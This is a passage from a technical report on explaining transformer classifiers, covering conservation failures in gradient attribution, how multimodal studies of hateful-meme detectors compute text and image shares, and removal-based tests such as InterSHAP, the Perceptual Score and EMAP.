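None of these variants makes the scores add up to a set total. The main theoretical objection to plain gradients in transformers is that they do not preserve the total being explained. Preserving it from layer to layer, as layer-wise relevance propagation aims to do, is called conservation. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced gradient-times-input's failure to conserve the total to two parts of the network.

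One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. A state of (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation turns it into (1, −1). A readout with weights 3 and 1 then gives a logit of 3 − 1 = 2. If the 3 rises to 3.1, the mean rises to 2.05 and the standard deviation to 1.05, and the output is still (1, −1). The gradients of the logit with respect to both numbers in the state are therefore zero, and gradient-times-input explains none of the logit.

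With more than two numbers, the individual scores can be nonzero, but their total is still close to zero. In practice, networks add a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, and Ali and colleagues prove that only the fraction ε / (ε + variance) of the relevance remains.

The other part is the softmax in each attention head. As in the one-layer model, changing a token also shifts the attention. In gradient-times-input, this adds a term that depends on how the query-key scores vary together with the token vectors. The explanation then gives some heads too much or too little weight.

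The gradients in gradient-times-attention pass back from the logit through the same normalisations and softmaxes, even though the method does not propagate relevance layer by layer. This is another reason its scores do not add up to the logit.

The 2022 remedy treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants when computing the gradient. In the example, the divisor stays at 1, the logit becomes x₁ − x₂, and the two inputs score 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Ali and colleagues compared this rule with rollout, the 2021 method and others on text, handwritten digits and molecules, and report that it did best in most tasks. Its drawback is that it gives no credit to a token whose only effect is to redirect attention.

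AttnLRP, a 2024 method, restores some of that credit by dividing the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. Suppose an attention weight of 0.3 and a value of 4 contribute 1.2 to the logit. The 2022 rule assigns all 1.2 to the value, while AttnLRP assigns 0.6 to each. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the query and the key. If the value came from an image patch and the query from a word, the 2022 rule would credit only the image, but AttnLRP could credit the word as well. Both rules conserve the total at this step, so conservation does not determine how much of it belongs to each modality.

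AttnLRP does not conserve relevance everywhere. Its softmax rule is the same as gradient-times-input, and if all query-key scores are zero, the softmax still produces equal weights but passes no relevance back. One justification is that the softmax then acts like a built-in constant, which belongs to no input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that rules that treat the attention weights as constants avoid passing relevance through the softmax. Many models add a position code to each input token, and according to *Revisiting LRP* (2025), ignoring the relevance of these codes also breaks conservation.

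### Maps that pass the tests but lose the total

Many newer image models restrict attention to small windows or merge neighbouring patches between layers. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures in *HiLRP* and found that no earlier method was reliable on all of them. Rollout is undefined when attention stays within windows. When they extended AttnLRP to five such models and used plain gradients wherever it had no rule, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large.

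These maps still did well in tests of whether they pointed at the object, because a map whose scores add up to zero still has a highest point. Such tests can be very easy. On images with a large object in the centre, a blob in the middle that was the same for every image scored nearly perfectly.

Nishankar and colleagues also found that faithfulness correlation was indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method where they could compute it, because masking regions often hardly changed the predictions. This casts doubt on FocusViT's lead in the same test and is hard to reconcile with Šula's correlations of 0.25 to 0.53. The difference may be partly because Šula replaced 20 whole patches at a time, which is about a tenth of the image for a ViT with 196 patches and much more for the CLIP model, whose patches are larger.

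Their own method, HiLRP, sorts a network's operations into four types and gives each type a rule that conserves relevance. It was the only method valid on every family of models by their two main criteria, conservation and agreement with sampled Shapley values. They exclude hybrids such as MobileViT, whose normalisation would need a further rule. HiLRP is built to conserve relevance, so its good result on conservation is expected. Its agreement with Shapley values is stronger evidence, because that test compares the scores with the model's outputs for different combinations of image segments.

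## Hateful-meme classifiers: turning token scores into a share for each modality

Many memes are hateful only because of how their text and image combine. The caption "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment next to a picture of a rose and an insult next to a picture of a skunk. *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis* (Miyanishi and Nguyen, 2023) uses this example and studies three transformer classifiers that detect hateful memes, Oscar, UNITER and VisualBERT. Miyanishi and Nguyen wanted to know whether each classifier relies on the text, the image or the connection between them.

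Miyanishi and Nguyen combined the scores of many tokens into one number for each modality. The most common such number is the modality share, the fraction of all attribution that falls on one modality's tokens. Miyanishi and Nguyen did not convert their results into percentages, but their method involves many of the same choices as calculating a share.

### Grouping scores within and between modalities

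The study used Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, which pairs many hateful memes with harmless versions that have a different image or a different caption. Miyanishi and Nguyen selected 162 hateful memes that had a harmless version. Most had only one, so the researchers created the other kind by inserting three randomly chosen captions or images.

They scored every pair of tokens with the formula of Hao and colleagues, which multiplies an attention weight by its average gradient as the weights grow from zero to their actual values. They then sorted the pairs into three groups: within the text, within the image, and across the two. For each group t, the result is

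M_t = mean_t(T₁, I₁) − mean_t(T₁, I₀) − mean_t(T₀, I₁)

T₁ and I₁ are the text and image of the hateful meme, T₀ and I₀ are harmless replacements, and mean_t is the average score of the pairs in group t.

The formula copies one that they apply to the classifier's output θ, such as the probability that a meme is hateful:

effect = θ(T₁, I₁) − θ(T₁, I₀) − θ(T₀, I₁)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and a classifier that calls every meme hateful scores −1. The study's formula is close to the usual measure of interaction, which also adds θ(T₀, I₀), the output when both text and image are harmless. Suppose that output is 0.1, the original text adds 0.3 and the original image adds 0.4, with no interaction. The output is then 0.8 for the hateful meme, and 0.4 and 0.5 for the two half-harmless versions. The study's formula gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, while the usual measure adds the 0.1 and gives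 0.

The difference is small if the classifier gives harmless memes a probability near zero. It matters more for the token scores, which need not be near zero for harmless memes. If a group averages 0.3 in all three versions, M_t is −0.3, even though replacing the text or image did not change the average. A negative M_t therefore does not mean the group counts against the class "hateful".

Averaging also has a large effect. A meme with 14 words and 100 image regions has 196 pairs within the text, 2,800 across the modalities and 10,000 within the image. If all three groups had the same total score, the average within the text would be 51 times the average within the image.

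It is also unclear which attention weights the scores refer to. Miyanishi and Nguyen took them from the "last hidden layer" and left out the class token. If this was the last attention layer and the classifier reads only the class token, the other tokens' gradients are zero, as in some Grad-CAM maps of vision transformers. The reported scores are not all zero, so the layer may have been an earlier one, or Miyanishi and Nguyen may have excluded the class token only as a token that others attend to. In any late layer, the modalities have already mixed, so a score within the image may partly reflect the caption.

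### What the scores showed about the three classifiers

When the hateful and harmless versions of a meme had the same image or the same text, the scores of Oscar and UNITER concentrated on the modality that differed, as Miyanishi and Nguyen expected. VisualBERT's scores favoured the text in both cases. Miyanishi and Nguyen attributed this to its earlier training on predicting hidden words and captioning images. When they replaced VisualBERT's encoder with one trained only on text, the preference for text became stronger. Scores not split by modality did not differ significantly between the classifiers.

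Changing the encoder moved the scores in the expected direction, which is useful evidence. Averaging over pairs cannot easily explain why VisualBERT differed from the other two classifiers either, since the formula was the same for all three. But neither result shows how much of a prediction comes from the text.

They also tested whether the grouped scores could predict the effect of replacing the text or image, by training a set of decision trees on the scores. They measured the AUC, the probability that the trees rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 50% by chance. The AUC was 94.1% for VisualBERT, 74.3% for UNITER, 60.8% for Oscar, and 75.6% for a single set of trees covering all three. For VisualBERT, the trees used the scores within the text most often.

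The result for VisualBERT connects the scores to the classifier's behaviour, which a heat map alone does not do, but the relationship was weak for Oscar. The test also cannot confirm the balance between text and image or the signs of the scores, because decision trees depend only on the order of the values in each group. Multiplying all the image scores by ten, or reversing all their signs, would leave the trees' predictions essentially unchanged.

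### Attention alone and gradient alone

In an appendix, Miyanishi and Nguyen computed the grouped results once with only the attention weights and once with only the gradients. The attention-only charts resembled the original results more closely than the gradient-only charts did. They concluded that attention determines a model's strategy and that the gradient adjusts the impact of individual components.

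A simpler explanation is that a product follows whichever factor varies more. If two groups have attention weights of 0.09 and 0.01 and gradients of 1 and 2, their products are 0.09 and 0.02. The group with more attention has the larger product, even though its gradient is smaller. This does not show that attention alone would explain a classifier adequately. In Liu and colleagues' violation test, adding the gradient substantially reduced the number of top tokens with the wrong sign.

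The study also argues mathematically that its scores approximate gradient-times-attention. This is correct if the gradient stays constant as the attention weights grow from zero, which it does not under saturation. The study then rescales all gradients to between 0 and 1, which removes the signs that could separate support from opposition, and concludes that the scores summed over many memes reflect differences in average attention.

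### An earlier study found that the image mattered more

Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, had reached the opposite conclusion about VisualBERT on the same dataset. They computed gradients for the text and image inputs of 500 memes, normalised them "by their magnitude", and summed them for each modality, ignoring empty text positions. The image total was larger in all four models they tested.

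The table adds two calculations of the image share to their averages. One uses the totals directly, and the other first divides the text total by 14, the average number of words, and the image total by 100, the number of image regions.

| Model | Text total | Image total | Image share from totals | Image share per word or region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 3.183 | 4.096 | 56% | 15% |
| ViLBERT, pre-trained on images with text | 3.130 | 4.145 | 57% | 16% |
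| VisualBERT | 3.006 | 7.705 | 72% | 26% |
| VisualBERT, pre-trained on images with text | 3.112 | 6.444 | 67% | 22% |

The last column is approximate because captions vary in length and the models split some words into pieces, but switching from a total to an average reverses the conclusion for every model. Hee and colleagues suggested that the image might have scored higher because there were more image regions than text tokens. Miyanishi and Nguyen averaged their scores, which may partly explain why they found a preference for text, although they also used a different attribution formula and compared hateful memes with harmless ones.

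The normalisation may have caused a further problem. Hee and colleagues do not give its exact formula, but one natural reading is that they divided each modality's list of gradients by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The sum of n numbers normalised this way cannot exceed √n, which is about 3.7 for 14 words and 10 for 100 regions. All the reported totals are below these limits. If this reading is right, multiplying every image gradient by ten would not change the totals, and they would measure how evenly the gradients are spread within each modality.

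Hee and colleagues cite *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) as agreeing with their result. That paper tested how well five models predicted hidden words and hidden image regions when the whole image or the whole text was removed. Removing the image made words considerably harder to predict, while removing the text had little effect on predicting regions. This tests dependence directly, but on different tasks, so it does not establish that the image matters more when the models judge a meme.

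### Using modality shares as a training penalty

In *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024) proposed adding the modality shares to the training objective, to change the balance between modalities as well as measure it. They were concerned that multimodal models often rely mostly on one modality and sometimes do worse than a model trained on a single modality.

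Their method multiplies each feature that comes out of a modality's encoder by the gradient of the model's highest output with respect to it. To get one number per modality, they take the square root of the sum of the squared products. Dividing this number by the total over all modalities gives the share a_m. The penalty is

Σ_m |a_m − r_m|

where r_m is the desired share. If audio has 74%, video has 26% and the target is 50% each, the penalty is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. Only the layers that combine and classify the features learn from this penalty, because the shares do not cover what happens inside the encoders.

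They tested the penalty on VGGSound, a collection of video clips that a model classifies by the sound in them:

| Training method | Audio/video share, without and with the penalty | Accuracy, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74/26, then 50/50 | 42.20%, then 42.01% |
| Random removal of features (dropout) | 72/28, then 51/49 | 43.16%, then 43.04% |
| Guidance from single-modality models | 57/43, then 50/50 | 49.37%, then 49.27% |

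The penalty produced the desired shares but did not improve accuracy. Yerramilli and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that other measures might reveal a benefit. Several comparisons were still unfinished. An equal split was also a doubtful target for this dataset. A model given only audio reached 38.89% accuracy, and one given only video reached 25.76%, so a model that relies more on audio may be using the better evidence.

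The shares may also have changed without any change in what the models depended on. Suppose two video features always have the value 1, and the classifier gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.2, so together they add 0.8 to the score. If training changes the weights to 1.6 and −0.8, they still add 0.8 for every clip, and the classifier behaves the same way. But the square root of the sum of squares rises from 0.63 to 1.79. If the number for audio stays at 1.79, video's share goes from 26% to 50%. The experiments did not check for this, though removing each modality from the models trained with and without the penalty would have been a simple test.

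*Merit* (2026) tests such penalties more directly. Its models use brain recordings (EEG) and behavioural signals to infer what a listener is attending to, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The paper defines a signal's contribution as the accuracy lost when that signal is shuffled. With EEG alone, accuracy was 69.2% and EEG's contribution was 39.7 points. With behavioural signals added, accuracy rose to 81.7% and the joint contribution was 54.4 points, but EEG's own contribution fell to 22.2 points.

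A penalty meant to make each signal contribute did not increase EEG's contribution. In models trained with some signals randomly left out, the penalty reduced it from 22.3 to 16.0 points. In models trained with all signals present, it was about 22 points with or without the penalty. These results concern a different kind of model and penalty, but they show why a penalty's effect needs to be measured by removing or shuffling inputs, even when the training objective refers to contributions.

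### Five ways to add up the same scores

All these studies had to choose how to combine positive and negative scores and how to handle different numbers of tokens. If token j has the score r_j, the image's share is

share = Σ_{j in image} g(r_j) / Σ_{all j} g(r_j)

The function g can leave the score as it is, take its absolute value, or set it to zero if it is negative. An average or the root of the summed squares can also replace the sum over each modality. *Text or Image?* (2024) applies the same kind of summing and normalising to Shapley values to calculate how much text contributes to hateful-meme classifiers.

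Suppose a meme has five words with scores of +1.0, +0.6, −0.8, +0.1 and +0.1. Its image has 100 patches, half with a score of +0.04 and half with −0.04.

| Way of combining scores | Text | Image | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute scores | 2.6 | 4.0 | 61% |
| Sum of positive scores | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53% |
| Root of the summed squares | 1.42 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Average absolute score | 0.52 | 0.04 | 7% |
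| Signed sum | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |

An author could report any of these figures as "the image's contribution". The individual scores are identical in all five rows, so testing their ranking or signs cannot show which share is right.

The sum of absolute scores is high because every patch adds to it, whatever the sign of its score. This sum grows with the number of patches even if their scores are only noise. The signed sum avoids this because noise tends to cancel out. In a model where removing a token lowers the logit by exactly that token's score, removing the whole image would leave the logit unchanged, consistent with the signed share of 0%. But removing only the 50 positive patches would lower the logit by 2.0, twice as much as removing the most important word. A model can therefore depend on the image even when the image's signed share is 0%.

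Averages depend on how finely the model divides its input. If each image patch were split into four smaller ones, each with a quarter of its score, the image's share would stay at 61% by the sum of absolute scores but fall from 7% to 2% by average score. Signed sums can produce shares that are negative or exceed 100%. If the text's total is +1.0 and the image's is −0.9, the overall total is 0.1, and the shares are 1,000% and −900%.

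Totalling the positive and negative scores separately would avoid some of this confusion. For the meme above, the totals are +1.8 and −0.8 for the text and +2.0 and −2.0 for the image. A reader can then see both the cancellation and the large number of small image scores, although the totals could still be unfaithful.

### A large share for a modality the model can do without

Even if everyone agreed on one formula, the share could differ from the effect of removing a modality. The one-layer classifier from the beginning of the report makes it possible to calculate the difference exactly. Let p_I be the attention that goes to the image in total and p_T the attention that goes to the text, with p_I + p_T = 1. Let s_I and s_T be the average projected values of the two modalities, weighted by attention. The logit is

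y = p_I s_I + p_T s_T

The image's scores add up to p_I s_I. If someone removes the image, all attention goes to the text and the logit becomes s_T. The logit therefore falls by

y − s_T = p_I s_I − (1 − p_T) s_T = p_I (s_I − s_T)

This applies the earlier formula for removing a single token to all image tokens at once. The effect of removing them depends on how much the image's value exceeds the text's, whereas the score total depends on the image's value.

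Suppose p_I is 0.8 and both modalities have a value of 2. The logit is 2, the image's scores add up to 1.6, and its share is 80%. Removing either modality leaves the logit at 2, so the two are fully redundant. The image's 80% share reflects only how the attention was divided between them.

The two results can also point in opposite directions. If the image's value is 1 and the text's is 3, the logit is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The image has the larger share, at 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%. But removing the image raises the logit to 3, making the model more confident, while removing the text lowers the logit to 1.

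As with single words, the comparison also depends on what replaces the image. Replacing it with a blank image lowers the logit by exactly the image's score total if the blank image receives the same attention and has a value of 0, but this needs to be checked for real blank images.

Redundancy also makes it hard to interpret tests that remove one modality. A lack of effect can mean that the modality has no useful information or that the other modality has the same information. Running the classifier on each modality alone helps separate these cases. *Loud or Silent?* (2026) points out that with only two modalities, removing one is the same as using the other alone, so the same two runs provide both kinds of evidence. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) estimates how much information is unique to one modality, shared by both, or available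 only from their combination. Its estimates are sensitive to noise and require access to the model's internal vectors.

### Adding a constant changes the share but not the prediction

Another problem arises because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Suppose a meme gets a logit of 2 for "hateful" and 0 for "harmless", which gives "hateful" a probability of 88%. Adding 8 to both logits gives 10 and 8, and the probability is still 88%.

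In the one-layer classifier, adding a constant c to every token's value adds c to the logit, because the attention weights add up to 1. If this happens for all classes, no probability changes for any input. But the image's share changes to

p_I (s_I + c) / (y + c) = p_I + p_I (s_I − y) / (y + c)

Suppose the image has a value of 3, the text has a value of 1, and each receives half the attention:

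| Constant added to all logits | Image value | Text value | Image score | Text score | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 8 | 11 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 55% |

With a very large constant, the share approaches the image's share of attention, which is 50%. The right constant can produce any other share. Removing the image lowers the logit by 1 in all three rows.

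In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) made the general version of this argument for gradients with respect to the input. Adding the same function g(x) to the logits of all classes leaves every probability unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. Since g can be any function, the gradient of a single logit can take almost any form. Training does not rule this out, because the loss is also unchanged.

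*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on an image classifier. A small alteration made all the logits depend strongly on one corner of the network's last grid of features. This changed the heat maps based on the logits, but not the probabilities or the heat maps based on them.

This problem also affects removal tests that measure a logit. If a model adds 4 to every logit whenever an image is present, removing the image lowers each logit by an extra 4, but this extra drop doesn't affect the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy instead.

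One solution is to compute attributions for a difference between logits. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-odds, which compare the predicted class with all the others and do not change when every logit shifts by the same amount. A classifier with a single output for "hateful" already has this property.

Even with log-odds, the shares depend on where the network stores a constant. As the two-word review showed, the network can store it in the token values or in the readout without behaving differently. In the example, moving 1 from both values to the readout raises the image's share from 75% to 100%, even if the classifier has only a single output.

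These examples do not show that ordinary training produces large shifts. Srinivas and Fleuret investigate why gradients in standard models often look well structured. But a percentage needs a meaningful zero point, and the classifier's predictions do not provide one. Ranking tokens within one modality is safer, because adding a constant often leaves the ranking intact if the tokens receive equal attention, though it can change the ranking if they don't.

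### When a modality share can still be useful

The main practical advantage of shares is that they take little compute. Gradient-times-attention scores every token with one forward and one backward pass, whereas removing each token of the 105-token meme separately would take 105 extra forward passes. This saving matters for heat maps, but much less for the split between modalities, because removing the whole text and then the whole image takes only two extra forward passes and no gradients.

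Percentages also make it easier to compare inputs whose logits differ in size. If the image share is usually between 40% and 60% but falls to 5% for one meme, a reviewer may want to find out why. Someone checking thousands of predictions could use the shares to select such memes, then remove each modality from them. The percentages do not have to be exact for this, as long as unusual values help to find predictions that deserve attention.

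Hasić and colleagues use attribution for this kind of screening, although they calculate it by changing the input rather than from attention. They compare each input's profile with those of a reference population, without assuming that a balanced split is desirable or that an unusual profile is an error. They compare signed values because absolute values hide signs and cancellation, and they convert absolute values into percentages only for display.

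Shares from gradient-times-attention can be compared in this way only if the model, the layers and the formula stay the same. Even then, caption length can cause false alarms, because with sums of absolute scores a long caption may give the text a larger share simply by having more words. Comparing memes with captions of similar length would reduce this effect. Screening also needs its own test, such as checking whether memes with unusual shares contain more errors than a random sample of the same size.

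### The argument against separate explanations for each modality

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that researchers should stop relying on tools designed for a single modality to explain models that combine several. One example is a system that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. A heat map highlights hazy areas of the lungs, and a separate text explanation highlights "cough". Both look sensible to a doctor, but the system may have ignored the X-ray and relied entirely on "cough", which often occurs in notes about pneumonia. Separate explanations cannot reveal this, so the doctor may believe that the image confirmed the diagnosis.

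The argument applies only partly to gradient-times-attention. In a single-stream transformer, the gradient for an image token depends on the caption, so a new caption can change the image scores. But the method still assigns all attribution to individual tokens and does not report interaction separately. Suppose one model adds a text value of 0.5 to an image value of 0.5, and another multiplies a text value of 1 by an image value of 1, so both output 1. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the sum, and 1 and 1 for the product. Each modality's share is 50% in both cases, although only the second model needs both inputs to produce any output. Equal shares could therefore describe either a meme whose text and image are each mildly offensive or one that is offensive only when the two are combined.

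Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations of multimodal models. The first concerns the influence of each modality. Let Δf_m be the change in the output when a neutral reference replaces modality m, and let ΔE_m be the change in that modality's explanation. There should be constants α_m > 0 and β_m ≥ 0 such that, for all inputs,

ΔE_m ≥ α_m Δf_m − β_m

The formula is meant to ensure that an explanation changes a lot when the model depends on a modality and hardly at all when it does not, but it guarantees neither. If removing the X-ray has no effect, Δf_m is 0 and the condition places no upper limit on ΔE_m, so an explanation that gives an ignored X-ray a large share would pass. If the output is a probability, Δf_m can never exceed 1, so setting β_m equal to α_m makes the right-hand side zero or negative and every explanation passes. The requirement also needs fixed constants and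 an upper limit on ΔE_m.

The second requirement, synergistic faithfulness, tests sufficiency and comprehensiveness for each modality separately, and requires the output to change by at least a set amount when the highlighted parts are removed. This would catch a map that highlights irrelevant parts of an image. But in the pneumonia example, no part of the X-ray affects the output, so even a correct explanation would fail the removal condition unless the required change for the image were zero. Redundant modalities cause the same failure, because the model can still make the same prediction from the other modality.

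The third requirement is stability, which means that a small change to one modality that preserves its meaning should have little effect on the explanation of either modality. In Agarwal's example, an image-captioning model gave the same caption after a slight change to a photograph of a dog, but the explanation ranked the concept "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador". Stability is useful for comparing inputs, but it doesn't ensure accuracy, since an explanation that always gave the image 50% would be perfectly stable.

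Some newer work reports interaction separately. *MSCR* (2026), a training method for balancing the use of modalities, measures the contribution of each modality alone and of their interaction. It averages the signed interaction over the dataset before taking the absolute value. If the interaction raises the output by 0.2 for half the inputs and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the reported value is zero, so a separate figure for interaction can also hide cancellation.

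Agarwal also calls for artificial tasks in which researchers know in advance how much each modality contributes, so they can check whether an explanation recovers those contributions.

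## Classifiers built to depend on one modality

Hasić and colleagues built an artificial task of the kind Agarwal asked for. Each input pairs a picture of a handwritten digit with a short text record containing another number. They drew the two numbers independently, so neither can be predicted from the other. One classifier learned to predict only the digit in the image, a second only the number in the text, and a third both together, as one of 100 classes. Each classifier combines Gemma-3-4B, a language model that also accepts images, with a small network that assigns the class.

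The image classifier was right for 95.4% of new inputs and the text classifier for 100%. A classifier that used the wrong modality would be right only about 10% of the time, so each one almost certainly depends on the intended modality. How much each modality contributes is less certain, because the irrelevant one could still shift a score slightly without changing the class. Hasić and colleagues therefore measured a hit rate, the percentage of inputs for which an explanation method gives the largest share to the right modality. They used 100 inputs per classifier and repeated the explanations with three random seeds. They report no hit rate for the classifier that needs both modalities.

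### Why a preference for images can look accurate

The gradient method in the comparison was input times gradient. KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP mask many combinations of tokens to estimate how much each token adds on average. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) designed MM-SHAP to measure the balance between modalities. InterSHAP, from *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025), replaces whole modalities and reports their interaction separately. EAGLE searches for evidence that is sufficient or necessary for an output, and *MultiViz* (2022) combines several analyses of multimodal models. Hasić and colleagues also included their own method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA).

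| Method | Image share, image classifier | Hit rate | Image share, text classifier | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 83.9% | 94.3% | 77.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 35.4% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 67.7% | 30.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 57.3% | 26.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 2.0% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 4.8% | 100% |

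A method that picks the image for 90% of inputs, whatever the classifier does, will be right for 90% of inputs on the image classifier and 10% on the text classifier. For any fixed preference, the two hit rates add up to 100%, so they average 50%. Input times gradient, which favors the image, averages 53%, barely better than a method that ignores the classifier. MM-SHAP, which favors the text, averages 62.5%, and KernelSHAP averages 70%. Testing only the image classifier would have put input times gradient far above MM-SHAP, and testing only the text classifier would have reversed the order.

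The shares support this reading. The image's share should fall from nearly 100% for the image classifier to nearly zero for the text classifier. It fell by 89 percentage points with InterSHAP and 83 with CMA, but by only 11.5 with KernelSHAP, 9.6 with MM-SHAP and 6.6 with input times gradient.

Hasić and colleagues did not investigate the cause. One possibility is that small, noisy scores for many irrelevant image patches add up to a large total, as can happen with hateful memes. This cannot be the full explanation, because MM-SHAP leaned towards text. In its original form, MM-SHAP divides the image into roughly as many patches as there are text tokens, which limits how much a modality's total can grow just because it has more tokens.

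The test has other limits. Digits and short records are much simpler than photographs and captions, and both classifiers use the same underlying model. Hasić and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves. Finally, the two classifiers are extreme cases. A method that can tell total dependence on the image from total dependence on the text may still confuse a 60/40 split with a 40/60 split.

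They did not test gradient-times-attention. It might also fail where input times gradient did, because both methods rely on the same kind of local gradient. But gradient-times-attention did much better in Liu and colleagues' violation test on transformers, so the failure may not carry over. Running gradient-times-attention on these same classifiers would directly test its modality totals.

### Four outputs, several ways to divide them

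Methods that replace whole modalities can start from four outputs of one classifier. They run it with the real image and text, with each modality alone, and with neither, and fill the gaps with a reference input. Suppose the scores for the predicted class are:

| | Real text | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 5 | 2 |
| Reference image | 1 | 0 |

If v stands for the score, the Shapley–Taylor split that CMA uses is

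image = v(image) − v(neither) = 2

text = v(text) − v(neither) = 1

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither) = 2

The three terms add up to 5, the difference between having both modalities and having neither. They make up 40%, 20% and 40% of that total.

Ordinary Shapley values have no separate term for the interaction. They average a modality's effect over the orders in which the modalities can be added. The image adds 2 if it is first and 4 if it is second, so its value is 3. The text adds 1 if it is first and 3 if it is second, so its value is 2. Each value includes half of the interaction, and the split is 60/40.

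*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) criticises an older index because its terms do not add up to the change in the score. In the example, the older index would give an interaction of 2 alongside Shapley values of 3 and 2, for a total of 7 instead of 5. InterSHAP builds on that index but avoids counting the interaction twice. *MSCR* describes a modality's main effect as its Shapley value minus its interactions with other modalities. If we subtract half of the interaction from each Shapley value here, the main effects are 2 and 1, and InterSHAP is 2 / 5, or 40%.

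Published formulas for InterSHAP differ. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, print a formula that leaves half the interaction in each main effect. It would give 17% for this example and 33% for a pure interaction. Their software probably subtracts those halves, because their check on artificial data with a pure interaction returned 99.7%. They also take the absolute value for each patient before adding the values up, so positives and negatives can't cancel as they can in MSCR's version.

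MM-SHAP computes each modality's share from the absolute Shapley values of its tokens. Suppose the image's values sum to 3 and the text is a single token with a value of 2. If the image were also a single token, its share would be 3 / 5, or 60%. If the image's 3 came from one patch with +4 and another with −1, its absolute total would be 5 and its share 5 / 7, or 71%.

### Tests based on accuracy

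The Perceptual Score (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) uses accuracy instead of the classifier's raw score. It replaces one modality with the same modality from a randomly chosen test example and measures the loss of accuracy. It never uses the "neither" cell. In the example, losing the image lowers the raw score by 4 points and losing the text lowers it by 3. These drops add up to 7 because both include the interaction. If the predicted class wins whenever its score exceeds 1.5, losing the image changes the answer but losing the text doesn't, so on this one input the accuracy-based scores would be 1 for the image and 0 for the text.

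LXMERT answered 68.97% of visual questions correctly. Replacing the image with another lowered its accuracy to 36.46%, and replacing the question lowered it to 27.41%. The scores are the sizes of these drops, 32.5 points for the image and 41.6 for the question. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 31.42% of the time. Gat and colleagues divide the scores by the gap between this baseline and 100% to compare tasks, or by the model's own accuracy to compare models.

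Gat and colleagues used the score to help explain why a training method called CSS had raised accuracy on a dataset whose answers have different frequencies in training and testing. On yes/no questions, replacing the image lowered the CSS-trained model's accuracy only from 83.11% to 82.52%. They suspected that CSS mainly changed how often each answer appeared in training. When they trained an older model with these altered answer frequencies but the original images and questions, it reached 57.54% accuracy, almost the same as the 57.89% reached with CSS.

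Parcalabescu and Frank object that accuracy cannot reveal dependence when the original answer is wrong. If a model answers wrongly because it misread an image, and is also wrong with another image, the image's score is zero. Accuracy can also miss dependence in tasks that ask whether a caption matches a photograph. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat beside a picture of a dog will probably also reject it beside a blank image, so its accuracy stays the same even if it compared the caption and picture carefully. *SHAPE* (2022) adds that replacements from the same class and from other classes have opposing effects, which can cancel in the overall score.

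LXMERT's MM-SHAP score on the same question-answering task is balanced, with 51.5% for the text. Its accuracy was 31% without the image and 8% without the question, but Parcalabescu and Frank think the gap reflects the task more than the model. A question that starts with "How many" narrows the answer to a number even without an image.

Their results also vary a lot within one model. LXMERT's text share was 35.5% on matching photographs and captions and 62.8% on mismatched pairs. This makes it hard to say that a model generally relies more on one modality. The method is also slower than a single gradient calculation, because it runs the model 2p + 1 times for p tokens. For LXMERT, this took about 15 seconds per pair on their hardware.

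### EMAP and interactions that do not affect accuracy

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested whether interactions improve a model's accuracy. Their method, EMAP, runs the classifier on every combination of the texts and images in a test set. It then replaces each original score with

average for this text over all images + average for this image over all texts − overall average

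This is the closest approximation, measured by squared error, in which text and image contribute independently. If the four-cell table were the entire test set, the averages would be 3 for the real text, 3.5 for the real image and 2 overall, so the score of 5 would become 3 + 3.5 − 2 = 4.5. Hessel and Lee compare the model's accuracy before and after this change.

In one artificial task, the class depended on whether two vectors, one in each modality, pointed in broadly the same direction. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8% with EMAP, close to the 50% expected from guessing. LXMERT's accuracy on visual questions fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on six of seven tasks with social media posts, the best interactive models lost essentially no performance, and the original model and its EMAP version chose the same label for over 95% of inputs on average. On the seventh, the F1 score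 fell by 2.4 points.

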